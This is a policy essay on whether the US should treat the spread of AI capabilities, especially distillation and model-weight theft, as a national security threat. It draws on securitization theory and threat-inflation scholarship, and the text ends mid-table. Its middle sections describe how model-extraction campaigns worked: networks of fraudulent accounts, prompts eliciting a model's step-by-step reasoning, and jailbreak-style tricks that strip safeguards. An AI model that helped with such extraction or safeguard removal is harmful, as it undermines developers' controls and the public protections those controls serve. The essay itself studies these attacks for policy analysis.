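# Treating the Spread of AI Capabilities as a Security Threat: Securitization, Threat Inflation and the Lessons of the Iraq Inquiries

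## How AI capabilities spread and how that became a security issue

Capability diffusion is the spread of AI capabilities, by any route, from the developers who first achieved them to others. Much of it happens through ordinary commerce and science, as companies sell access to their models, researchers publish methods and engineers change jobs, but some of it is theft. Since October 2022 the US government has increasingly treated diffusion as a national security issue. It began with advanced computer chips, and by 2026 its concerns also included the text that AI models produce for paying customers.

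A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Helen Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, estimated in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a leading model's weights probably fill several terabytes. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable in existence at the time) on servers they control and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. Other developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone may download, run and modify these open-weight models. The difference matters for safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block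 harmful requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. A company that hosts its own model can monitor how customers use it and tighten the filters, but it can't do either for a copy on someone else's machine.

Six Chinese companies come up repeatedly in the dispute: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), MiniMax, Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) and StepFun (Step). They have built competitive models at much lower cost than their American rivals and release many of these models with open weights. Mahmood (2026), testifying to a House committee for the America First Policy Institute, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

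The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, which require government permission before goods, software or knowledge are transferred to foreign countries or people. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, including Chinese ones. The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, entered the dispute later, when they publicly warned about the Chinese laboratories.

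### Five routes

Of the ways AI capabilities spread, theft of a model's weights gives the recipient the most. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the policy research organisation RAND, found that a thief needs only two other things to run the model. One is computing power, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The other is the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The thief doesn't need a research team, months of research or the money for training, which can run to hundreds of millions of dollars. The owner cannot get the model back. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked, and called the leak irreversible.

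Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, transfers much less. The recipient gets a set of answers and can use them to train selected skills into its own model, but Toner told the senators that nobody can steal a whole model this way. The developer's consent is only partial. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, sell answers but restrict their use in building competing systems. They can close a customer's account to prevent further access, but they cannot recall answers the customer has already stored. The following sections use "model copying" to mean both weight theft and distillation.

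A developer that openly releases a model gives the public everything a thief would get, and the release is as irreversible as a theft. RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, so its spread can be controlled only before publication.

Access to chips and hosted models is different because the recipient gets the means to build or use a capability but never holds the other developer's model. The seller consents to this access, and advanced chips may also need a US government licence. A chip is hard to recover once it has crossed a border, but a supplier can cut off rented computing and hosted models. Reuters' sources, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), said that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas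 computing. The sources were anonymous and the figure is a forecast, but it gives some idea of how much losing access can slow a developer.

The last route is independent rediscovery, in which a second team reaches the same result by its own work. The first developer need not share anything, so its consent is not required and there is no transfer to reverse. Rediscovery also tends to get easier with time. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reported that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a result three years later takes about 4 per cent of the original computing power.

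Rediscovery is not always fully independent, since few teams work in isolation. A training method may fit into one sentence, and Toner noted that researchers often carry such secrets with them when they take jobs at other companies or in other countries. Staff also give ideas away in conference talks and casual conversation. Some people steal them. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took details of how the company develops its technology, and in January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. An outsider who sees only the finished model will struggle to tell how its developers came by their methods.

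Most models are developed through several routes at once. A laboratory may rent American chips, use published methods, train partly on a rival model's answers (distillation) and then publish the weights, which makes the capability available to everyone. Claims about distillation depend on how much each route contributed to the result, which has to be established by evidence.

### How distillation works

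The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, wanted to transfer the abilities of a large, slow model (the teacher) to a small one that is cheaper to run (the student). They started from the observation that an image classifier gives every possible label a probability, and that the probabilities of the wrong labels carry information. For example, a classifier has a very small chance of mistaking a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of mistaking it for a carrot. A student that learns to reproduce all the probabilities also learns which labels the teacher treats as similar, which a list of correct labels would not show.

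Many of these probabilities are too tiny to affect training, so the method first flattens them. If $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for label $i$, its probability is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the "temperature", is normally 1. A higher $T$ brings the probabilities closer together and makes the small ones visible to the student. In a test on handwritten digits the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training material. After they corrected a single setting, the student still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, a digit it had never seen, because the teacher's probabilities for the other digits had shown it how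 far each one looked like a 3.

A language model does something similar at every step of a text, giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. The 2015 method would need those probabilities, but commercial interfaces seldom expose them, so the customer usually sees only the chosen tokens. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article on the current dispute, concluded that the method in its technical sense is impossible through an API. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the teacher's probabilities are then replaced by 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for all others. Matching the teacher becomes ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on example texts. Specialists call this "black-box" distillation, and both *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language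 Models* (2025) and *SODA* (2026) describe fine-tuning on the teacher's responses as the standard way to do it.

The developer writes or gathers a large number of prompts, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, usually throwing out the bad ones. It then trains its own model on the prompts and answers, adjusting the weights to make the teacher's answer to each prompt more probable. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because the answer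 to one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

The teacher model can supply reasoning and grades as well as answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed company account so far, describes prompts traced to DeepSeek that asked Anthropic's model Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished response. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, so that its grades could steer another model's training. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it described resellers who get around the ban with networks of fraudulent accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together.

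The sample prompt that Anthropic published asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which any business customer might want. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The case against a laboratory therefore rests on patterns in traffic records, which are held by the company making the accusation. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accused and publicly supports export controls, which it argues for in the same post. These interests are a reason to want a second look at the data, but not to dismiss Anthropic's account.

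Anthropic's security argument is that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the original. This is plausible because a developer can copy coding skill by collecting answers about coding, and has little reason to collect refusals as well. But Anthropic's post presented the loss of safeguards as an expectation, without tests of the finished models, and a developer who copies a model can add new safeguards.

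Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists American and Chinese developers, including NVIDIA and DeepSeek, that train specialist versions of a model in mathematics or coding and then distil them into a single model. These developers own the teacher model or have its weights, so they can use token probabilities that an API customer never sees. The American companies object to competitors using their models as teachers, in breach of the companies' terms and often through false accounts.

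### From chips to answers

The first American controls targeted hardware. In BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials justified them by saying that China used advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the controls to a worldwide licensing system for chips and added new controls on some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The rescission also removed the control on weights. By then attention had moved to distillation and to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

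- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- 23 February 2026: Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.
- 22 April 2026: A House committee advances a bill to sanction model copiers, as noted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.
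- 23 April 2026: The White House accuses actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation.
- June 2026: A US government order restricts access to two Anthropic models.
- July 2026: Commerce officials raise distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, according to AsiaOne.
- September 2026: The NSA, CISA and the FBI publicly accuse all six Chinese companies.
- 19 November 2026: A BIS rule takes effect on data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies.

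Official language hardened, though not always consistently. An April White House memorandum by the science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities of "exploiting American expertise and innovation", according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). But Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reported that Kratsios also argued that models built this way stand on "fragile foundations" and may not hold up. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Five months earlier, Toner, working from public information, had thought distillation unlikely to be even the main reason these companies keep up.

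The agencies may know things that Toner did not. Still, in both accounts Chinese laboratories distil American models and gain something by it, and the accounts differ only over how much. The size of that gain affects what a government should do. If distillation is the core of Chinese progress, blocking it could halt much of that progress, and heavy burdens on ordinary customers might be justified. If it is one factor among several, the same effort could draw money and attention away from protecting weights and preventing insider theft, as Toner warned. A claim can therefore be true and important but still be a poor guide to policy if the people who make it state it more strongly than the evidence allows.

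## Securitization and when it is justified

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. Scholars at a peace research institute in Copenhagen developed the theory from the late 1980s, and their approach is known as the Copenhagen School. The theory helps to separate the size of a danger from what a government gains and gives up by treating it as a matter of national survival. These two questions are often confused in the dispute over distillation.

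### Security as a speech act

In the 1980s many scholars and activists wanted to extend "security" from armies to the environment, welfare and migration. Wæver (1995), in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, objected that these reformers shared the traditionalists' assumption that more security is always better. He drew instead on the idea from the philosophy of language that some utterances perform an act rather than describe something, such as betting, promising or naming a ship. Wæver argued that calling something a security issue is also an act of this kind. A state representative who applies the word to a development claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". On this view an issue is "a security problem when the elites declare it to be so", and Wæver saw no easy way to stop elites from using the word to protect themselves.

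Wæver did not deny that dangers such as an approaching army can be real, but a danger's existence doesn't settle how a government should handle it. Someone with authority has to choose. For him, calling something a security problem also meant claiming that it could destroy a state's ability to govern itself, so the state had to deal with it before anything else.

Three years later Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), in *Security*, turned the idea into a scheme that researchers could apply to cases. The securitizing actor is whoever presents the issue as a threat, usually a government but sometimes a party, a lobby or a company. The referent object is what the actor says is threatened and has a right to survive, such as a state, an economy or humanity. The audience is the people the actor has to convince. Exceptional measures are steps that normal rules would forbid, such as secret decisions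 or limits on basic rights. Presenting an issue as an existential threat is only a securitizing move. It becomes securitization if the audience accepts it enough to "tolerate violations of rules that would otherwise have to be obeyed".

The book also lists facilitating conditions, which make the audience more likely to accept a security argument but do not guarantee it. The speaker should follow the familiar plot of such arguments, with a mortal threat, a point of no return and a way out. It also helps if the speaker holds a position the audience trusts on such matters, as a general does on invasion, and if the threat resembles things people already fear, such as tanks or poisoned water.

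How much acceptance counts as success is less clear. Buzan and his co-authors required only that the argument win enough support for someone to credibly propose an emergency measure, even if no one adopted it. Others require that such measures be adopted. Oels (2012) reported that talk of climate change as a security threat had produced no undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures, and that its securitization had therefore failed by the Copenhagen School's standard. The choice of test matters for AI because security language is already common, but many of the measures are ordinary laws and regulations.

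### Ordinary politics, risk and emergency

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed public issues on a scale from nonpoliticized to politicized to securitized. The state leaves nonpoliticized issues alone and nobody debates them. Politicized issues are part of public policy and require decisions and money. Officials handle securitized issues quickly and may break normal legal and social rules to do so. In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) pointed out that almost no issues are nonpoliticized in this sense, because states regulate nearly everything in some way. They redefined the category as issues that experts settle by consensus and technical measures, without political or media attention. Distillation fitted that description for about a decade after Hinton and colleagues published their method.

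An issue such as tax policy can be fiercely political without being securitized. Legislators who disagree still accept that they are weighing one good against another, and that the losing side can try again next year. A securitizing actor denies that survival can be weighed against other goods, because a state must survive to enjoy them.

Some security talk fits neither description. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that treating something as a risk is a different speech act from treating it as a threat. Threats are direct causes of harm, and the natural response is to stop them, whereas the politics of risk deals with the conditions that make harm possible and leads to long-term precaution. For example, a city at risk of flooding raises its dykes and changes its building rules.

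Officials who treat model copying as a threat name the companies that copy and try to stop them. Officials who treat it as a risk would ask which capabilities are dangerous in anyone's hands, and might then require safeguards, identity checks for bulk customers or tests before release. The risk approach would apply to American developers too. Corry acknowledged that it has its own dangers. A possible harm never quite goes away, so a precaution against it can become permanent without anyone declaring an emergency.

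### Audiences, routines and experts

In the founding texts, the decisive event is something a person says. Balzacq (2011), in *Securitization Theory*, called this the philosophical version of the theory and complained that it makes securitization resemble a wedding, which succeeds if the right people say the right words in the right circumstances. He preferred a sociological version, in which a speaker uses metaphors, emotions and stereotypes to try to persuade a particular audience at a particular moment, and the audience has its own experiences, interests and power. He added that many security problems develop "with little if any discursive design", out of practices that nobody intended as a securitizing move.

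This version explains more about the dispute over AI. By the time Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its models, US officials had been restricting China's access to chips for more than three years, and Congress was used to thinking of Chinese AI as a rival's weapon. The same accusation would probably have puzzled legislators in 2018. Audiences also differ. An engineer who distils models at work is likely to understand the word "attack" differently from a senator who first heard of the technique in a hearing.

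Moving the emphasis from speakers to circumstances makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Vuori defends the older version partly for this reason, arguing that it can take context seriously while keeping the responsibility of those who speak security in view. The audience remains a weak point in both versions, and *The Audience in Securitization Theory* puts it first among the parts of the theory that still need development. For US policy on model copying, the audience could be the committee that votes on a bill, the officials who write licensing rules or the voters who pay little attention to either. The theory gives no rule for choosing among them.

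Didier Bigo, the leading figure of what scholars call the Paris School, put even less emphasis on speeches. He studied the police, border guards and intelligence officers who handled migration in Europe, and argued that insecurity is largely a product of their daily work. By compiling watch lists, sharing databases and competing for budgets, they connect migration to crime and terrorism whether or not a minister gives a speech about it. Croft, in a survey of European security scholarship, calls the approach of Bigo and his colleague Jef Huysmans "insecuritization theory".

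US export controls show why this matters. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before it takes effect, but Congress has exempted export-control rules from that requirement. Officials can therefore extend the controls to a new product without declaring an emergency or persuading an audience to tolerate a broken rule. Because the exception is routine, anyone who looked only for dramatic speeches would miss it.

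Hansen and Nissenbaum described a different source of power, which they called technification. A speaker presents an issue as one that only technical experts can resolve, so that the proposed answer seems politically neutral or obviously desirable. Their example was cyber security, where a US computer science board warned in 1991 that a terrorist might soon "do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb", and that the country's luck would run out. No such disaster had happened, and few people outside the field could judge how likely one was. In 1998 the founders of the Copenhagen School dismissed cyber security as a securitizing move that had not spread to other issues. By 2009 Hansen and Nissenbaum could cite a presidential commission, a national strategy and a NATO-backed defence centre in Estonia as evidence that the move had succeeded.

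They also explained why the warnings were persuasive. Few voters care about a computer network for its own sake, so speakers linked it to things people do want to protect, such as banks, power supplies and ultimately the state. Claims about distillation depend on a similar chain, from a company's servers to the American lead in AI to national security, and each link needs its own evidence. Technification makes the first link especially hard to check, because the accusing company holds the traffic records. The audience then accepts expertise and authority in place of evidence, which is a reason to give independent experts access to those records.

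### From "distillation" to "theft"

A securitizing move can work through vocabulary. For example, one can call training on a rival model's answers distillation, a distillation attack or model theft.

| Wording | Actor | Referent object | Audience | Measures it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Distillation" | Engineers and researchers, with no securitizing intent | None, or at most a company's contract rights | Other engineers, customers, courts | Terms of service, closed accounts, lawsuits |
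| "Distillation attack" | Anthropic, in February 2026 | The American lead in AI, and people exposed to models without safeguards | Policymakers and other AI companies | Detection, account bans, export controls |
| "Theft" or "stealing" | The White House, as Axios presented its April accusation | American innovation and national security | Congress, allied governments, the public | Sanctions, warnings from security agencies |

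"Distillation" names a technique, and a reader needs more facts to know whether anyone did something wrong. "Attack" implies an attacker and a victim, and it makes defence the obvious response. "Theft" implies property and a crime, and it makes distillation easy to confuse with the theft of weights. Officials who picture a stolen model may choose remedies that suit stolen weights, such as guarding servers, but these don't stop a customer from buying answers under a false name.

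The terms overlapped in use more than the table suggests. Computer scientists wrote about "stealing" models through their public interfaces as early as 2016, with no foreign government in mind, so the stronger words were available long before anyone wanted sanctions. Anthropic used the mild and the middle term in the same post. Axios put "steal AI secrets" in its headline about the White House accusation, but the September warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI referred to distillation "campaigns" in its title. By choosing one term over another, speakers told their audience which rules ought to apply.

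Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, objected to the term "distillation attacks" in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (May 2026). He called it "horrible" and proposed "jailbreaking or abuse" instead. Lambert agreed that some Chinese laboratories were hacking or tricking interfaces to extract information that the developers did not mean to reveal, and that it was important to stop them. In his view, the wrong lies in those methods, and calling it "distillation" will lead people who influence the field's rules but know little about the field to suspect the whole technique. He had seen a similar loss of precision with "open source" and "open weight", which most people now merge into "open models".

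Lambert gave examples of how much ordinary work would fall under suspicion. NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and his own institute's Olmo models are distilled from a mixture of open and closed ones. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI. It is also not always clear what counts as distillation. A team might use a commercial model to produce examples for a small program that turns PDFs into text, use that program to prepare a much larger set of documents, and then train a new model on them. Lambert asked whether the new model counts as distilled from the commercial one, and there is no settled answer.

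Anthropic has a partial defence, because its post called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" before turning to illicit uses, and so drew the distinction Lambert wanted. Lambert replied, in effect, that one careful sentence would be forgotten as the phrase was repeated. Balzacq's version of the theory gives some reason to take this prediction seriously, since legislators who hear a slogan seldom read the post behind it. Lambert also has an interest here, since he builds open models and feared that new rules would deprive American academics and small companies of the Chinese models they rely on.

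His replacement doesn't cover every case, though. "Jailbreaking" fits a user who tricks a model into exposing hidden reasoning, and "abuse" fits thousands of false accounts. Neither fits a company that opens one account in its own name, asks ordinary questions and trains a competing model on the answers. That company has broken a contract but hasn't hacked anything. "Unauthorized distillation" would cover all the cases but is less emotive, which may be why nobody campaigns for it.

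Whether the securitizing move succeeded depends on the test. By May, Lambert could list a bill that had left committee, executive action, and congressional scrutiny of American companies that build on Chinese models. This more than meets the 1998 book's standard, which only requires the argument to make exceptional measures a credible proposal. But a bill that has left committee is still ordinary politics, and the move had not yet succeeded that spring by the stricter test that Oels applied to climate change.

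### What studies of AI policy have found

The language used in a single dispute may not be typical. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 American speech acts from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary", then counted the codes and recorded which ones appeared together. They treated urgent language about an enemy as a sign of a logic of threat, and references to underlying causes of harm and to conventional regulation as signs of a logic of risk.

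Government texts divided along these lines. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of coded passages and "militarization" 1.60%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the contrast mainly to the institutions' different missions. They also noticed that threat language was more common under the first Trump administration and risk language under Biden, but considered the evidence too limited to draw a conclusion.

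The caution is sensible, because the main comparison has the same weakness. The two documents differ in institution, president, year and subject. A commission on national security will write about armies whatever its view of the danger, so a high count for "militarization" may reflect the commission's assignment more than any attempt to move AI out of ordinary politics. The study also examines what speakers said but not whether audiences accepted it, which is the second half of securitization.

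They also found that most of the scientific and technical statements treated humanity as the referent object, meaning the thing in danger, a pattern that scholars call macrosecuritization. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. National security bodies spoke mostly of the United States and its rivals. A dangerous model threatens humanity equally whether a Chinese or an American company publishes it. But if the referent object is the American lead, the developer's nationality becomes central, and an American model that anyone can download may even count as a success.

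In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025. They measured which terms appeared together unusually often within a window of fifteen words or phrases. In the EU texts, "safety" was most closely associated with "health", as in the rules for machinery or medical devices. In the American texts, it was most closely associated with "robustness". In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability". Guo and Zhang concluded that the three governments regulate different things under one name, and that international agreement on "AI safety" may therefore hide a deeper disagreement.

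The European result looks solid, since "health" appeared in 975 windows, but the American one looks weak. "Robustness" appeared in only 15 windows, which is what a single use of the word would produce if the window advances one word at a time. The American texts also seem to deal mainly with domestic uses of AI, in fields such as education, employment and finance. A reader who took them as the whole of US policy would conclude that Washington regards AI as an engineering problem, and would miss the chip controls. The Chinese comparison is also difficult, because Chinese has one word for both safety and security, so a word count will combine them.

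Jinghan Zeng's 2021 article on the securitization of AI in China adds domestic mobilization as a motive, which the American studies neglect. Zeng argued that the central government presented AI as a security matter to rally groups such as local officials, companies, intellectuals and the public. Rivalry with other great powers, the party's concern for its own rule and old anxieties about technological backwardness made the message persuasive. He warned that the approach could damage Beijing's own goals for AI. The American and Chinese governments can thus each use the other's progress to mobilize effort and money at home, and then quote the other's language as proof of the threat.

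### For and against treating an issue as security

Wæver preferred "less security, more politics!", and he drew his main evidence from the Cold War. Communist governments in Eastern Europe treated contact with the West as a threat to their survival, which gave them a pretext to suppress it. Western supporters of détente reassured those governments about their borders and their existence, so that trade, travel and human rights could be negotiated. Wæver thought this gradual desecuritization helped prepare the changes of 1989 but did not bring them about by itself. He also doubted that security language suited the environment, because environmental damage is mostly unintended, while security has traditionally dealt with hostile intentions. The word "security" also suggests that the state should provide the defence.

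Both doubts apply only partly to AI. Some model copying is deliberate, and a rival government may be behind it. But the spread of capabilities through published research, or through independent discovery by a second team, involves no hostile intent, and a policy designed to defeat an enemy will work badly against it.

HIV/AIDS is the strongest counter-example to a general preference for ordinary politics. In January 2000 the United Nations Security Council held a meeting on AIDS in Africa, the first time it had treated a disease as a matter of peace and security. Stefan Elbe asked in 2006 whether this was wise. He thought the security label could bring attention and money to an epidemic that many governments had neglected, but he also saw several dangers. Responsibility could move from civil society to armies and intelligence services, which have the power to override the liberties of infected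 people. States could reserve treatment for soldiers and elites, on the ground that these groups keep the country secure. Help for poor countries would depend on the donors' national interest, and would be easy to withdraw once that interest changed. Describing the illness as an overwhelming threat would also work against efforts to reduce its stigma.

Elbe did not think that securitization theory could resolve the dilemma. He hoped that people who knew the dangers of linking AIDS to security could do so in less harmful ways. Later events don't resolve the dilemma either. In 2003 the United States committed $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS abroad, but President Bush presented the programme largely as an act of mercy, so it is hard to say how much of the money was due to the security argument.

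Securitizing AI involves a similar trade-off. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that Washington might order AI companies to protect their weights purely to keep them from China, and that the order would also keep them from criminals and terrorists, so a narrow national motive would benefit everyone. But the same motive could lead each government to develop AI faster and less cautiously. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect depends less on the referent object than on how officials describe the threat and which measures they choose.

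Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, has tried to set out when securitization is morally permissible, borrowing the structure of her answer from just war theory. Her 2011 article set three conditions, and her book *The Morality of Security* (2019) expanded them into separate rules for starting, conducting and ending securitization, five of which cover starting it.

Floyd requires an objective existential threat, one that endangers survival "regardless of whether anyone has realized this" (quoted in E-International Relations). Wæver's theory leads to the objection that if people know threats only through what others say about them, nobody is neutral enough to certify one. Floyd answers that people can still make fallible judgements, and that for hostile actors they can look for evidence of both intentions and capabilities. This seems right, since otherwise there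 would be no way to tell a false alarm from a true one. Her requirement is a high bar for distillation. A company's loss of customers to a cheaper rival plainly does not meet it, but a copied model that gave many people serious help with a biological weapon might.

The referent object must also deserve protection, which for Floyd means that it helps to satisfy basic human needs. A government that starves its population cannot justly securitize its own survival. Critics can reply that most states meet the needs of some people and neglect others, so the test gives a clear answer only in extreme cases. The test still poses a problem for the common argument that "the American lead" in AI must be protected, because a lead is a relative position that a country can lose while still meeting its people's needs. Anyone who wants to securitize the lead has to show that losing it would harm something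 that does qualify, such as the country's ability to defend itself.

Floyd also requires that the actor sincerely intend to protect the referent object it names. This condition is the hardest to apply because motives are hidden and usually mixed. Floyd suggests comparing what actors say with what they do. An AI company that warns about copied models gains if the government restricts its competitors, but it may also believe the warning. Its response to measures that reduce the danger without benefiting it commercially, such as letting independent investigators examine its records, would be better evidence of its intentions.

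Floyd also requires a sincere actor with a just cause to expect securitization to do more good than harm. This forecast is uncertain, and a single total can hide who is harmed. Most of the people hurt by a restriction on Chinese models, such as the academics and small companies in Lambert's example, would not be the people it made safer. A government could satisfy Floyd's condition on paper by giving great weight to an unlikely catastrophe and little to everyday losses.

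Finally, securitization must have a better chance of success than the alternatives, including ordinary politics. This is hard to judge because nobody can observe the results of a policy that was never tried, and a true emergency leaves no time for experiments. But model copying leaves some time. Companies can verify customers, limit bulk access and sue for breach of contract, and officials can measure how far these steps reduce the problem before they ask for exceptional powers.

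Once securitization has begun, Floyd requires that the measures aim only at the threat, do as little harm as possible, respect basic human rights and stop when the threat has passed. The usual objection to such rules is that the officials who judge whether a threat has passed often run the programmes that depend on the threat. Controls sometimes end for other reasons. Most of the AI Diffusion Rule ended, but not because anyone had found that the danger was over.

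## Threat inflation, honest error and reasonable caution

Floyd's conditions depend on someone judging how real and how large a threat is, and people who want a policy have a reason to distort that judgement. Political scientists call this threat inflation. Thrall and Cramer (2009) define it as an attempt by leaders and other influential people to make a threat seem larger or more urgent than "a disinterested analysis would justify". The definition appears in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a collection of essays prompted largely by the Iraq war. They admit that many scholars, including several contributors to the book, find the definition imperfect.

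### The disinterested observer

The word "disinterested" is the weak point. In most security disputes, the people who hold the evidence also have something to gain, such as a budget, a contract or an election. Neutral observers seldom see that evidence, and they can also be wrong.

Thrall and Cramer report a harder objection from realists, who explain states' behavior by the insecurity of a world without a common government. Realists argue that leaders focus on the worst case because they can never be sure of a rival's intentions. On this view, no leader could have been certain that Iraq had no hidden weapons, even with inspectors in the country. In hindsight, a claim may turn out to have overstated the threat, but at the time people usually cannot tell which claims go beyond what is plausible.

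Uncertainty is a reason to give a wide range, and a leader who is unsure but claims to be certain misdescribes the evidence, whatever turns up later. Whether a claim is inflated depends on the evidence available when the speaker made it, so an inflated claim can turn out to be true by luck, and a false one can be honest.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offered four tests for threat inflation. The first asks whether a claim goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible. The other three rely less on a neutral judge, because a careful reader can look for the signs in the statements themselves. The second sign is a run of worst-case claims on largely unrelated questions, since honest mistakes should sometimes understate the threat. The third is a double standard, where officials accept thin evidence for alarm but demand strong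 evidence against it. The fourth is circular reasoning. According to Kaufmann, the Bush administration treated Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

The word "attempt" in the definition is also a problem, because it suggests that the speaker knows the claim is exaggerated. Psychologists have found that people tend to attribute a rival's arms purchases to its hostile character, and their own to their situation. An official with this bias can inflate a threat sincerely. Other scholars in Thrall and Cramer's survey blame domestic politics, in which officials and industries benefit from alarm, or a national identity that shapes whom a society fears. The right remedy depends on the cause, since disclosing financial interests will do little about a sincere bias. But an exaggerated claim misleads the public whatever its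 cause, so it makes sense to judge the claim first and the motive afterwards.

### Three things that resemble inflation

Suppose the evidence supports a 15% chance that a copied model will help someone build a biological weapon. An official who tells Congress that the model is nearly certain to do so is inflating the threat. An analyst who misreads a test and reports 60% in good faith has made an honest error, and will normally correct it when a colleague points it out.

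A planner might ask hospitals to rehearse for such an attack without giving any probability. This misleads nobody as long as it is labeled as worst-case planning, but the label is easily lost when someone condenses a long document into a speech. Someone else might argue from precaution, reporting the 15% accurately but calling for action anyway because the attack would kill so many people. Critics can dispute that argument openly because they have the real number.

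Some people defend overstatement. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, describes a long tradition of it among those who want to prepare the public for sacrifice, and Thrall and Cramer mention the view that bold foreign policies may even require it. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, grants that appeals to fear can bring rewards, but uses China and climate change to show that they also carry risks. The defence assumes that the leader has already judged the policy correctly and only needs the public to agree. If the leader is wrong, the people who could have noticed the mistake have been relying on a false estimate of the threat.

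### When a measure is worth its cost

A measure against a threat is worth taking if

$$p \times e \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the probability that the threat is real, $e$ is the share of the harm that the measure would prevent, $L$ is the size of the harm and $C$ is the full cost of the measure, including its cost to people who did nothing wrong. Take a harm of 100 units and a measure that would prevent a fifth of it and costs 5. The measure pays only if $p$ is above 5 ÷ (0.2 × 100), or 0.25. If the harm is 400 units, the threshold falls to about 0.06.

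| Harm ($L$) | Probability reported | Expected harm prevented | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 (honest) | 3 | 5 | Do not act |
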